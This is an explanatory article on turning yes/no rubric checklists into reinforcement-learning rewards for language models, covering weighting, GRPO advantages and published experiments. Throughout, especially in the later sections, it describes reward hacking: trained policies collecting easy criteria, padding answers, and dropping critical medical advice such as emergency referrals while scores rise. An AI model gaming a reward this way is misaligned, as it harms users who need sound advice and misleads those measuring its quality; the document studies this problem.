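# Adding up yes/no checklist items into a training reward for language models

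## How a list of yes/no checks becomes a graded reward

A rubric reward is a score, calculated from a checklist, that is used to train a language model. Each prompt has its own list of requirements for a good answer. An AI judge reads the model's answer and decides yes or no on each requirement, and a program adds up the yeses. Since 2025 many research groups have trained models this way on medical advice, scientific explanation, creative writing and other tasks where nobody can look up the right answer.

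The training method is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. Each whole answer receives a number, called the reward, and an optimizer then changes the model's parameters so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

In the recipe behind ChatGPT, which Lambert (2025) sets out step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward comes from a second network trained on people's choices between answers. Mathematics and programming allow a simpler approach, in which an ordinary program assigns the reward by checking whether a final answer matches the key or code passes its tests.

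No such program exists for grading replies to a parent who writes that their baby has a fever. Two good replies may have almost no sentences in common, and an accurate reply may still omit the one thing the parent needed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write that factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and the quality of the reasoning all matter at the same time in such domains.

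A rubric breaks the assessment of an answer into criteria. Each criterion is a single requirement, such as "tells the user to seek urgent care", and usually carries a weight. The judge, itself a language model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes these minimal criteria as questions of "whether" rather than "how much".

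### Adding up the verdicts

Let $v_k$ be 1 if the judge marks criterion $k$ as met and 0 if not, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that criterion. For a rubric of $K$ criteria, the additive reward is the share of the total weight that the answer collects:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this formula to train models in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and much of the later work builds on theirs. When the weights are positive, the division keeps $R$ between 0 and 1, however many criteria the rubric has.

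Most of the experiments use two collections of rubrics. HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations against 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks. For 3,671 of those conversations, it also has consensus criteria, drawn from a set of 34 that several physicians validated for critical behaviours such as emergency referrals. For RubricHub, a training set, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gathered about 110,000 prompts from medicine, science, writing, instruction following and chat, and had language models write the rubrics. Its medical and writing prompts average more than 30 criteria each.

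Some criteria describe faults, such as recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. HealthBench subtracts points for these. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. The score is the sum of the points for every criterion the judge finds the answer meets, including faults, divided by the total positive points available. A bad enough answer therefore scores below zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric training in medicine and other domains, uses the same fraction as a training reward but limits it to between 0 and 1.

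The alternative is to reward an answer for avoiding the fault. In Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, an answer earns a fault's weight by not committing it, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. Gunjal and colleagues do this by wording the criteria so that avoiding the fault satisfies them, as in "The response avoids misinformation".

These conventions look more different than they are. Take a rubric with ten points for good content and one fault worth five:

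| Answer | Subtracting faults | Crediting their absence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 content points, no fault | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| 6 content points, with the fault | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Empty reply | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 content points, with the fault | −0.2 (0 after the cut-off) | 0.2 |

An empty reply gets a third of full marks under the second convention, but the second reward is a linear rescaling of the first. If $P$ is the total of the positive points and $N$ the total of the fault points, the second reward equals the first one times $P$, plus $N$, all divided by $P + N$. Both conventions therefore put the answers in the same order, with the gaps between them in the same proportions, and the most common training method discards the scale anyway. The exception is when rewards are cut off at zero. An answer whose total is negative then ties with an empty reply, and further faults don't lower its reward.

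Li and colleagues left out negative criteria. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, which scored 66.2 on HealthBench when trained on positive criteria alone and 63.2 when penalties were included. They attribute the difference to judges being less accurate on negative criteria, so the result is weak evidence against penalties themselves.

### How fine the total is

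Ten yes/no criteria of equal weight give eleven possible rewards, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. A judge who gave the whole answer a whole-number score from 0 to 10 would have as many. Shan and Shao (2026) describe binary checklists as easy to aggregate but coarse in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, which is fair for a single item but not for the total.

Unequal weights can make the scale much finer. Three criteria with weights 1, 2 and 4 produce eight different totals, one for every combination of verdicts. $K$ criteria allow up to $2^K$ levels, which is 1,024 for ten criteria. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) derives this limit as a special case of a general rule that the number of reward levels is at most the product of the number of levels on each criterion.

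Real rubrics produce far fewer distinct reward levels than the maximum, because different combinations of passed criteria can add up to the same total. If ten criteria have whole-number weights between 1 and 10, the total can only be a whole number from 0 to 100, so there are at most 101 levels.

Bhattarai and colleagues consider the finely graded reward an advantage. Early in training most answers are poor, and a strict pass/fail test would fail nearly all of them, leaving the optimizer nothing to compare. Partial credit separates the bad answers from the slightly less bad. The grading can also leave room for reward hacking, which means raising the reward while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. A single yes/no criterion adds no further reward once it is met, but the policy can still raise the total one criterion at a time.

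Adding up the points discards the information about which criteria an answer met. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first criterion gets the same reward as one that meets only the other two. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) states as a formal result that any two answers to the same prompt with equal point totals receive the same reward, whichever criteria the points came from.

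### Two answers to one message

Suppose a user writes that their father has had crushing chest pain for twenty minutes. The rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. The critical one is that the answer tells the user to call an ambulance now. The other nine are easy to meet, such as naming possible causes, asking what medicines he takes, or suggesting that he sit down.

Answer A tells the user to call an ambulance and meets four of the easy criteria, so its reward is 0.5. Answer B never mentions an ambulance but meets eight of the easy criteria, so its reward is 0.8.

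Almost anyone would prefer that the user receive A. B scores higher because it meets enough other criteria to make up for the one it misses. This is called compensation, and any sum allows it. A reader also can't tell from a reward of 0.5 whether the response includes the critical advice. Ten yes/no verdicts have 1,024 possible combinations. Of these, 252 give a reward of 0.5, and half of those 252 fail the critical criterion.

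This worry also applies to benchmarks. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, built a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 unweighted yes/no criteria per case. They warn that an average over criteria can reward answers that get scattered points right but omit key safety checks. This makes a benchmark score misleading, and when the average is used as a training reward, it also makes such answers more common.

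### From rewards to updates

Most rubric experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report by the company DeepSeek on a mathematical language model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in that report and 8 in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

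Answers A and B are in a group of four. Answer C also calls for the ambulance and meets five easy criteria. Answer D doesn't call for it but meets seven easy criteria. The group's average reward is 0.65, and the standard deviation is about 0.112.

| Answer | Critical criterion | Easy criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | 4 | 0.5 | −1.34 |
| B | missed | 8 | 0.8 | +1.34 |
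| C | met | 5 | 0.6 | −0.45 |
| D | missed | 7 | 0.7 | +0.45 |

The optimizer reinforces B and D, the two answers that leave out the ambulance, because they come out positive. Both answers that call for an ambulance come out negative.

*CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that an advantage, before it is divided by the standard deviation, splits exactly into one part per criterion. Each part is the criterion's share of the total weight times the difference between this answer's verdict and the group's average verdict. In the example, every criterion has a share of 0.1. Half the group meets the critical criterion, so it contributes 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.05 to answer A's advantage, which is the right direction. Answer A meets four of the easy criteria and the group's average is six, so together they contribute 0.1 × (4 − 6) = −0.2, four times as much in the opposite direction. The total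 is −0.15.

If every answer in the group gets the same verdict on a criterion, that criterion adds nothing to the difference between their rewards, however large its weight. This is harmless when every answer meets the criterion, but less so when none does. If a policy gives the critical advice one time in ten, the chance that none of eight independent answers contains it is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43 percent. Training on those groups then depends only on the easy criteria.

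Zhu and colleagues point out that standard training gives the same advantage to every token (word fragment) in an answer. When B scores higher, the optimizer reinforces its useful remarks about medicines, but also whatever B wrote where it should have said to call an ambulance.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the advantages depend only on the relative sizes of the reward gaps within the group. If all the gaps in the example were ten times smaller, giving rewards of 0.635, 0.665, 0.645 and 0.655, the advantages would still be −1.34, +1.34, −0.45 and +0.45. This is why a rubric's convention for negative criteria makes so little difference.

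It also means one verdict can have a large effect. Suppose three answers score 0.6 and a fourth scores 0.7 because the judge credited it with one more criterion. The fourth answer gets an advantage of +1.73, more than B got for its much larger lead. If that verdict was a mistake, the model gets a large update unrelated to quality.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes the general point that when rewards are noisy and close together, the division magnifies very small differences to values of order one. Leaving it out improved both the quality and the variety of answers in that paper's experiments, but they used a reward model trained on preferences, not a rubric, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. Zhu and colleagues also omit the division in their rubric training, so that groups with nearly equal rewards do not get disproportionate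 weight. In the case above, omitting it reduces the push from a single stray verdict to +0.075, but answer A's advantage is still negative, at −0.15.

### Where researchers disagree

The arithmetic shows that an additive reward can give B the higher score. Researchers disagree about how often this happens in real training and what causes it. Gunjal and colleagues argue for using rubrics as a reward because many explicit checks guide a judge better than a request for one overall score. On that view, it is acceptable for B to score higher occasionally, and sensible weights should keep this rare.

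*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the worse answers to adding up the criteria. Each criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward however hard it is to meet, so a policy that maximizes the total will meet the easy criteria and neglect the hard one. Mahmoud and colleagues instead argue that weak judges credit criteria that the answer does not meet, and that rubrics omit important failures, so even an accurate judge can score a worse answer higher.

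If quality drops because the items are added up, combining the same criteria in another way, with the same judge, should restore it. If the judge and the criteria cause the drop, a more accurate judge and a fuller rubric should be enough, without changing how the items are added.

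## The case for many small checks over one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues write that reward models trained on people's preferences tend to favour superficial features, such as length and formatting, and that their scores are hard to interpret. Asking a language model to rate each answer from 1 to 10 is simpler, but the model then has to work out what a good answer to each prompt would contain.

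A checklist spells out what a good answer needs. Its supporters expect that the judge's questions will be easier to answer and that small, cheap models will be good enough as judges. They also expect that people will be able to read the reward item by item and that partly correct answers will earn some credit.

### Easier questions

A judge that gives an answer one overall score must decide what matters, check each point and weigh the results, all at once. It only has to check one point when it is asked a yes/no question such as "Does the answer tell the user to seek urgent care?"

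*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) roughly estimates how much information an overall judgement loses. Suppose a judge compares two stories on $K$ equally weighted criteria at once, including originality. A difference in originality shifts the overall difference by only $1/K$ of its size, and that shift is mixed with differences in coherence, style and the other criteria. The information a noisy comparison gives about a difference scales with the square of that fraction, so an overall verdict gives about $1/K^2$ as much information about originality as a comparison on originality alone, or about a hundredth as much with ten criteria.

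The calculation assumes that the judge is equally noisy on both questions. An additive reward also loses part of the advantage, because once a program has added up the ten verdicts, the optimizer again receives one number, in which originality counts for a tenth. The sum should still be less noisy than one overall verdict, as long as the judge's mistakes on different criteria are mostly unrelated.

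In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a judge compares answers to the same prompt one criterion at a time, instead of giving yes/no verdicts. Each answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The paper avoids absolute scores because a policy can raise them without improving.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of narrow questions. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Four small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family wrote answers of varying quality to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model then listed the ways an answer could fail, phrased each as a yes/no question, and gave it an importance weight from 0 to 100.

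The same 72-billion-parameter model acts as the judge, scoring the response from 0 to 100 on each yes/no question. It does this 25 times per question, and a program averages the scores. Some requirements are exact enough for code to check, such as whether a sentence contains the word "dense". For those, the item's score is the average of the judge's score and the code's result, which counts as 0 or 100.

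Viswanathan and colleagues used the weighted mean over all checklist items to decide which of two answers to an instruction was better. They kept the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained on these with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers instead of scoring new ones during training.

Two comparison versions used no checklist. In one, the same judge gave 25 overall scores from 0 to 100. The other used Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as did the checklist version.

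| Benchmark | Before training | Judge, no checklist | Judge and code, with checklist | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (format instructions) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench (requirements met) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 | 82.0 |
| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 | 69.5 |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 51.3 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 33.5 | 28.8 | 36.2 | 44.8 |

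Training on the judge's overall scores made the model slightly worse on most benchmarks and clearly worse on AlpacaEval. Training with the same judge and a checklist improved the model on all five benchmarks. The code checks don't explain the difference, since the model still scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them.

One of the paper's examples suggests that an overall score can fail to separate good responses from bad ones. The task was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. When the judge used a checklist to assess whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate translation, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0.

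The results against reward models are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Checklists did better on the three benchmarks built from explicit constraints, but the Skywork reward model did better on both general benchmarks, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval.

Checklist scores were also worse than Skywork's at predicting which of two answers people prefer, as measured by RewardBench. They scored 80.7 against Skywork's 89.9 on difficult chat prompts, and 71.4 against 93.0 on safety. Greater accuracy in judging whole answers therefore can't fully explain the better training results. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that a checklist pushes the model to attend to every part of an instruction, while other kinds of feedback may let it ignore some parts.

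### One rating with the rubric in view

Gunjal and colleagues compared the additive reward with another way of using the same rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, sampling 16 answers per prompt, on about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many science prompts. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the rubrics with access to a reference answer for each prompt. The instructions specified 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, and the average was 7.5.

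Each criterion belongs to one of four categories with a fixed weight: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.8 for pitfalls (0.9 in a later version of the paper).

In the explicit variant, GPT-4o-mini judges each criterion, and a program adds up the results to get the reward. In the implicit variant, the judge is given the answer and the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 10. The two baselines also use a 1-to-10 rating, one based on only the prompt and the answer, and the other with the reference answer also provided.

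| Reward | HealthBench, 1,000 conversations | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Bare rating | 0.249 | 0.341 |
| Rating with reference answer | 0.316 | 0.378 |
| Four generic criteria, added up | 0.247 | 0.349 |
| o3-mini rubrics, added up | 0.256 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, added up | 0.298 | 0.303 |
| o3-mini rubrics, one rating | 0.311 | 0.386 |
| GPT-4o rubrics, one rating | 0.319 | 0.366 |

The best HealthBench result is 28 percent above the bare rating. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, instead reports "up to 31%", along with 7 percent for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The best variant was the single rating with the rubric in view, though people often cite these figures as evidence for checklist rewards.

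The explicit sum gained 20 percent on HealthBench with GPT-4o's rubrics but only 3 percent with o3-mini's. On GPQA Diamond, both sums scored below the bare rating, but scores varied by up to 0.05 between repeated evaluations, enough to obscure most of the differences on that benchmark.

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge balances the criteria for each prompt better than fixed, hand-set weights do. That reading is plausible but awkward for the additive reward, because it means the rubric helped most in this experiment when the judge did not break its assessment into separate verdicts.

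Rating responses against a reference answer, with no checklist, came within 0.004 of the best rubric result on HealthBench and beat both explicit sums. The models that wrote the rubrics had also seen the reference answers, but the judge giving bare ratings had not, so much of the 28 percent may come from knowing what a good answer contains. In another experiment from the same paper, rubrics that o3-mini wrote with reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 35.9 percent, compared with 32.4 percent for rubrics it wrote without them.

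A result from Viswanathan and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. They also tried checklists that a model wrote from the instruction alone, so the judge could have inferred everything in them. Training on these still beat training on the overall scores, by 84.3 to 76.1 on InFoBench and 72.8 to 70.3 on FollowBench. So breaking up the question seems to help with instruction following, at least when the items get graded scores.

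### Smaller judges

Judging 16 answers to a prompt item by item, with an average of 7.5 criteria per answer, takes 120 verdicts, while scoring them overall takes 16 ratings. This extra work is one reason supporters of rubrics care whether a small judge model is good enough.

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric helps language models judge answers, using 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had vetted. OpenAI's o3 wrote a worse version of each, for instance by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. Judge models of different sizes, from 3 billion parameters up, then rated both versions. Judges of every size were more likely to rate the original higher when they had a rubric, and the smallest improved the most.

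They also trained policies with four different judges. The table gives the resulting scores in percent.

| Judge used in training | Bare rating | Rating with rubric in view |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3 | 27.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 25.4 | 26.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 24.9 | 25.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 22.0 | 26.7 |

The smallest judge improved so much that it overtook two larger ones. But the 14-billion-parameter judge barely improved, so the claim that small judges benefit most in training is based largely on one of the four rows.

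Gunjal and colleagues attribute the improvement to breaking the evaluation into binary criteria, but in both tests the judge with a rubric gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The results are good evidence for showing a small judge a checklist, but they don't establish that its yes/no verdicts on single criteria are reliable, as an additive reward requires.

### Reading the reward

One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics illustrates the argument from readability most clearly. It is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a man with severe acidosis. The standard formula yields 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous, so the reference answer is about 150.

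Suppose one answer works through the formula correctly and recommends the full 780 without a warning. A judge might credit it for the formula, the worked steps and the patient's data, worth 2.4 of the 5.2 available points, for a reward of 0.46. Another answer recommends 150, explains why and warns of the risk, but shows no calculation. It earns 2.5 points and a reward of 0.48.

The two rewards are almost equal, but the verdicts show that the first answer failed the criterion on safe dosing, which a pair of overall ratings would not show. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that one can work out which of two answers the rubric favours from the verdicts on each criterion, but can't work out which criteria either answer met from the preference alone. Separate verdicts also let researchers find the kinds of criteria on which a judge makes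 mistakes.

All of this helps the people running the training, but the optimizer still receives only the total scores, 0.46 and 0.48. In their instructions for writing rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues call a response invalid if it misses an essential criterion, yet the sum only deducts that criterion's share.

A readable reward is also easy to repair. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, the trained model sometimes gave a high-level overview of a response instead of writing the response itself. They suspected reward hacking, so they added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material, and suit the context. A reward model trained on preferences has no checklist to edit in this way. However, separate verdicts can only reveal failures that the checklist covers, so somebody had to read the answers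 to notice this one.

### Credit for partial success

Supporters also value partial credit because it lets the optimizer learn from groups in which every answer would fail a strict test.

In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 10,000 questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics, physics and chemistry. For each question, OpenAI's o3 wrote a reference solution and then a rubric, with factual criteria for intermediate and final results and process criteria for the reasoning steps. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model marked each criterion yes or no.

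Their rubric reward gives full marks to an answer that meets every factual criterion, so that the policy can take a different route to the right result without losing points. Any other answer receives the usual weighted share.

They compared this with a pass/fail check of the final answer and a 1-to-10 rating against a reference answer. The figures are average scores over twelve benchmarks.

| Reward | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
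|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.8 | 44.6 |
| Pass/fail on the final answer | 42.9 | 52.3 |
| 1-to-10 rating | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Rubric | 43.6 | 53.7 |

This is a fairer test than comparing rubrics with bare ratings, because the judge giving ratings also had a reference answer. The benchmarks check final answers, so a policy can't score well on them just by covering more points. The rubric did better than the rating at both model sizes. For the larger model, it won on nine of the twelve benchmarks, but for the smaller model, the rubric's average lead of 0.2 points is too small to mean much.

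Partial credit adds little to pass/fail here. The larger model gained 9.1 points from rubric training and would have gained 7.7 from checking the final answer alone. Bi and colleagues also report that a rubric with only factual criteria scored 53.5, almost the same as the full rubric, even though process criteria make up 72 percent of the total. Partial credit may be worth more on tasks with no checkable answer, where pass/fail isn't available, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

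The argument from partial credit mainly favours rubrics over pass/fail, because a 1-to-10 rating gives partial credit too. Bi and colleagues reply that the ratings were noisy and made training less stable. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that counting yes/no verdicts produces many ties, although a ten-level rating does too.

### Which tests, and how much training

Several of the largest gains come from benchmarks that are scored much like the training reward. HealthBench is a weighted sum of a judge's verdicts, and InFoBench and FollowBench count the requirements an answer meets. Li and colleagues report that their 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 69.3 on HealthBench, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. This result shows that rubric training is very good at producing answers that satisfy physicians' criteria, but the model could have raised its score partly by learning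 to mention more points without giving better advice.

There is less evidence from other kinds of test. Bhattarai and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on rubrics derived from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. It earned 71.7 percent of the available reward on rubrics held back from training. It also improved on GSM8K, MATH and two versions of GPQA, which have definite right answers and no connection to the training documents. So the model learned something more general than how to score well with its judge. The comparison is with the model before this training, so we don't know whether an overall rating would have done as well.

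Some supporters also expect rubrics to resist reward hacking. Bi and colleagues write that their binary scores effectively reduce the risk, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* describes rubric rewards as "less prone to over-optimization" than preference reward models. Testing this would require continuing to train while tracking quality with an independent measure, and checking whether the rubric reward diverges from it.

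None of the comparisons in this section tracked held-out quality during training. Gunjal and colleagues stopped after 300 steps. Bi and colleagues ran 400 steps, saved the model every 40 and reported the best saved version, which would hide any decline near the end. Viswanathan and colleagues trained on fixed pairs, so their policy could not learn by trial and error which answers the judge overrates. Experiments that did track held-out quality during rubric training, including those in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, found that it can fall while the reward keeps rising.

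## The case that the sum pays for the easiest criteria

In one medical prompt from RubricHub, a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident asks what could be causing it. The rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. An answer earns 10 points for listing concrete warning signs that need urgent attention. It earns 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user has just said, and 7 for describing whiplash or neck strain as common after a collision.

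Repeating the user's story and mentioning whiplash take almost no medical judgement, yet together they are worth more points than covering the warning signs. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses this rubric as an example and argues that a policy trained on the sum will learn to collect such easy points.

### A fixed rate for every criterion

Let $p_k$ be the chance that the judge marks criterion $k$ as met in the policy's answer to a prompt. The policy's expected reward is then

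$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_k w_k p_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

This holds even if the verdicts on different criteria are correlated, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Raising $p_k$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 times the criterion's share of the total weight to the average reward. In the car accident rubric, that is 0.0043 for the warning signs and 0.0034 for repeating that there was an accident. This gain is the same however hard the criterion is to meet and whatever else the answer gets right.

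Some criteria are harder to meet than others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares deciding correctly how urgently a patient needs care with reminding the patient to drink fluids. If the two have equal weights, they add the same amount to the reward. A small model can't reliably do the clinical reasoning that the decision requires, but it learned almost everything it needs for the reminder before this training. Maximizing expected reward therefore doesn't favor the decision over the reminder.

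A criterion is easy for a language model if it takes little training to make the model meet it often. Suppose training adjusts one number per criterion, the log-odds of meeting it. A small change in that number changes the expected reward in proportion to $w_k \, p_k (1 - p_k)$, where $w_k$ is the criterion's weight and $p_k$ is the probability that the policy meets it. The factor $p_k(1-p_k)$ is 0.25 for a criterion that the policy meets half the time and about 0.02 for one that it meets 2 percent of the time, so with equal weights the gradient is about 13 times as large for the easier criterion. The factor also falls to about 0.02 once the policy meets a criterion 98 percent of the time, so easy criteria should dominate early in training and matter less later.

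Economists have studied the same problem in wages. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker who divides effort among several tasks and earns a fixed rate for measured performance on each. The worker adds effort to a task until a little more is no longer worth the rate, and if the tasks compete for the same attention, a higher rate on one draws effort away from the others. For example, critics of paying teachers by test scores expect it to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. In another example, a building contractor's courtesy and attention to detail matter a great deal but can't be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is then better than a bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The problem in these examples comes from the unmeasured tasks. If an employer can measure a task without error,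 the right rate can produce any level of performance on it. The theory therefore applies most directly to whatever a rubric leaves out. For the criteria a rubric includes, it suggests changing the rates, but reweighting did not help in the one attempt that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also objects to a plain weighted sum because it allows compensation.

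This argument concerns the training objective and doesn't prove what training will find, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* acknowledges. An answer that meets every criterion, including the critical one, still gets the highest possible reward. Easy criteria can displace hard ones only if something forces a choice, such as a limit on length, the model's ability or the amount of training. Even without displacing anything, easy material can do harm by making the critical advice harder to find.

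### Coverage rises and appropriateness falls

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on RubricHub's medical prompts for 300 steps, with ByteDance's Doubao-mini as the judge. The paper then tested the trained model on HealthBench in two ways, with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the judge.

The first score, coverage, uses the criteria that physicians wrote for each conversation. The median conversation has 11 criteria, according to Zheng and colleagues. Papers on rubric training usually report coverage.

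The other score, appropriateness, uses HealthBench's consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training. These criteria measure whether the answer makes the right decision for this user. Only about two of them apply to each conversation, so missing one can halve the score.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Appropriateness | 54.1 | 26.0 |
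| Average length in characters | 3,000 | 11,700 |

The figures after training are averages over three runs, and appropriateness fell in all three. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were similar, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5.

Appropriateness also fell early in training. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the 4-billion-parameter model every 50 steps, its appropriateness on a sample of 300 conversations had dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50, and it ended at 23.8. Stopping after a few hundred steps, as many rubric experiments do, would not have avoided the problem.

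One test conversation consists only of the message "My baby has a fever." The trained model's reply was 10,890 characters long and, according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, failed both consensus criteria for the case. One criterion requires an emergency referral that is brief and direct enough not to distract the parent from seeking care. The other requires the reply either to ask for the missing facts that determine whether this is an emergency or to explain what to do in each likely situation.

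The reward penalized length only above 4,096 tokens, and the average trained answer was well below that, assuming roughly four characters per token. But length doesn't seem to be the whole problem, since a version of the training that produced much shorter answers did not restore appropriateness.

The trained models lost little medical knowledge. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the smaller model's score fell by 2.6 points and the larger model's by 0.2.

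The fixed-rate argument alone doesn't explain these results. If hard criteria offer a poor return, the policy should be slow to learn them, but appropriateness fell to less than half its starting level. To explain why the model got worse at something it could already do, we also have to assume that the extra material does damage, or that the reward barely falls when good advice disappears.

The appropriateness score also complicates the case against sums, because it is itself a weighted sum with the same formula as coverage. A sum over about two well-chosen criteria showed a loss where a sum over a longer list showed a gain. The result therefore depends on what the criteria check as well as how a program combines them.

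Using rubric scores to select training answers did no such harm. RubricHub includes example answers, each the highest-scoring of six candidates on its rubric. Training a model to imitate them raised appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3. Some of that gain may come from the quality of the candidates, but the result suggests that the damage arises when training rewards a model for finding new ways to raise the score.

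### How far to trust the scores

AI judges, not clinicians, produced both scores, and the size of the fall depends heavily on which judge one asks.

| Judge | Appropriateness before | Appropriateness after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 |

Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the judge used in training. In its scores, appropriateness fell by only 8 points and coverage rose by 17.7, compared with 5.5 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. Appropriateness fell in all three judges' scores, which is good evidence of a decline, but the 28-point figure is much less certain.

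The researchers checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro against physicians' verdicts on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a consensus criterion. Its balanced F1, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. It matched the physicians on emergency referrals, but on the criteria for complex responses it scored 0.45 and they scored 0.57. These results are reassuring about the judge in general, but the physicians labeled HealthBench's existing answers, so the check doesn't show how well the judge grades the much longer answers that rubric training produces.

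In a further test without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna each compared 300 pairs of medical answers, one from the trained model and one from the untrained model. They were instructed to consider, in this order, whether an answer addresses the question, fits the person asking, is accurate and avoids unnecessary length. Each model compared every pair with the answers in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

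DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 136 pairs and the trained model in 71, with no stable preference in the other 93. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 229 and the trained model in 16. The consensus criteria therefore don't fully explain the fall in quality. However, the judges were told to count unnecessary length against an answer, and a judge without that instruction might have favored the trained model more often.

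### Editing answers before any training

If the additive reward favours points that are easy to earn, this should be visible without training a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases in specific ways and recording how the reward changes. The changes below are in points out of 100.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
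| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so its +1.1 gives an idea of how much the reward changes for no good reason. Naming an item has a large effect by comparison. For the car accident patient, this might mean adding the words "CT scan" without explaining when one is necessary. A criterion in the medical rubrics is worth around three points on average, so a bare mention raised the reward by as much as meeting two criteria would. Naming only the general topic did not raise the reward, which suggests that the judge gives credit for recognizable specifics.

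Deleting the key advice lowered the score by less than a point, or by about two points compared with a paraphrase. If the effects add up, an answer that drops its most important recommendation and names one more item would score about six points higher. A policy that did this would behave much like the trained model.

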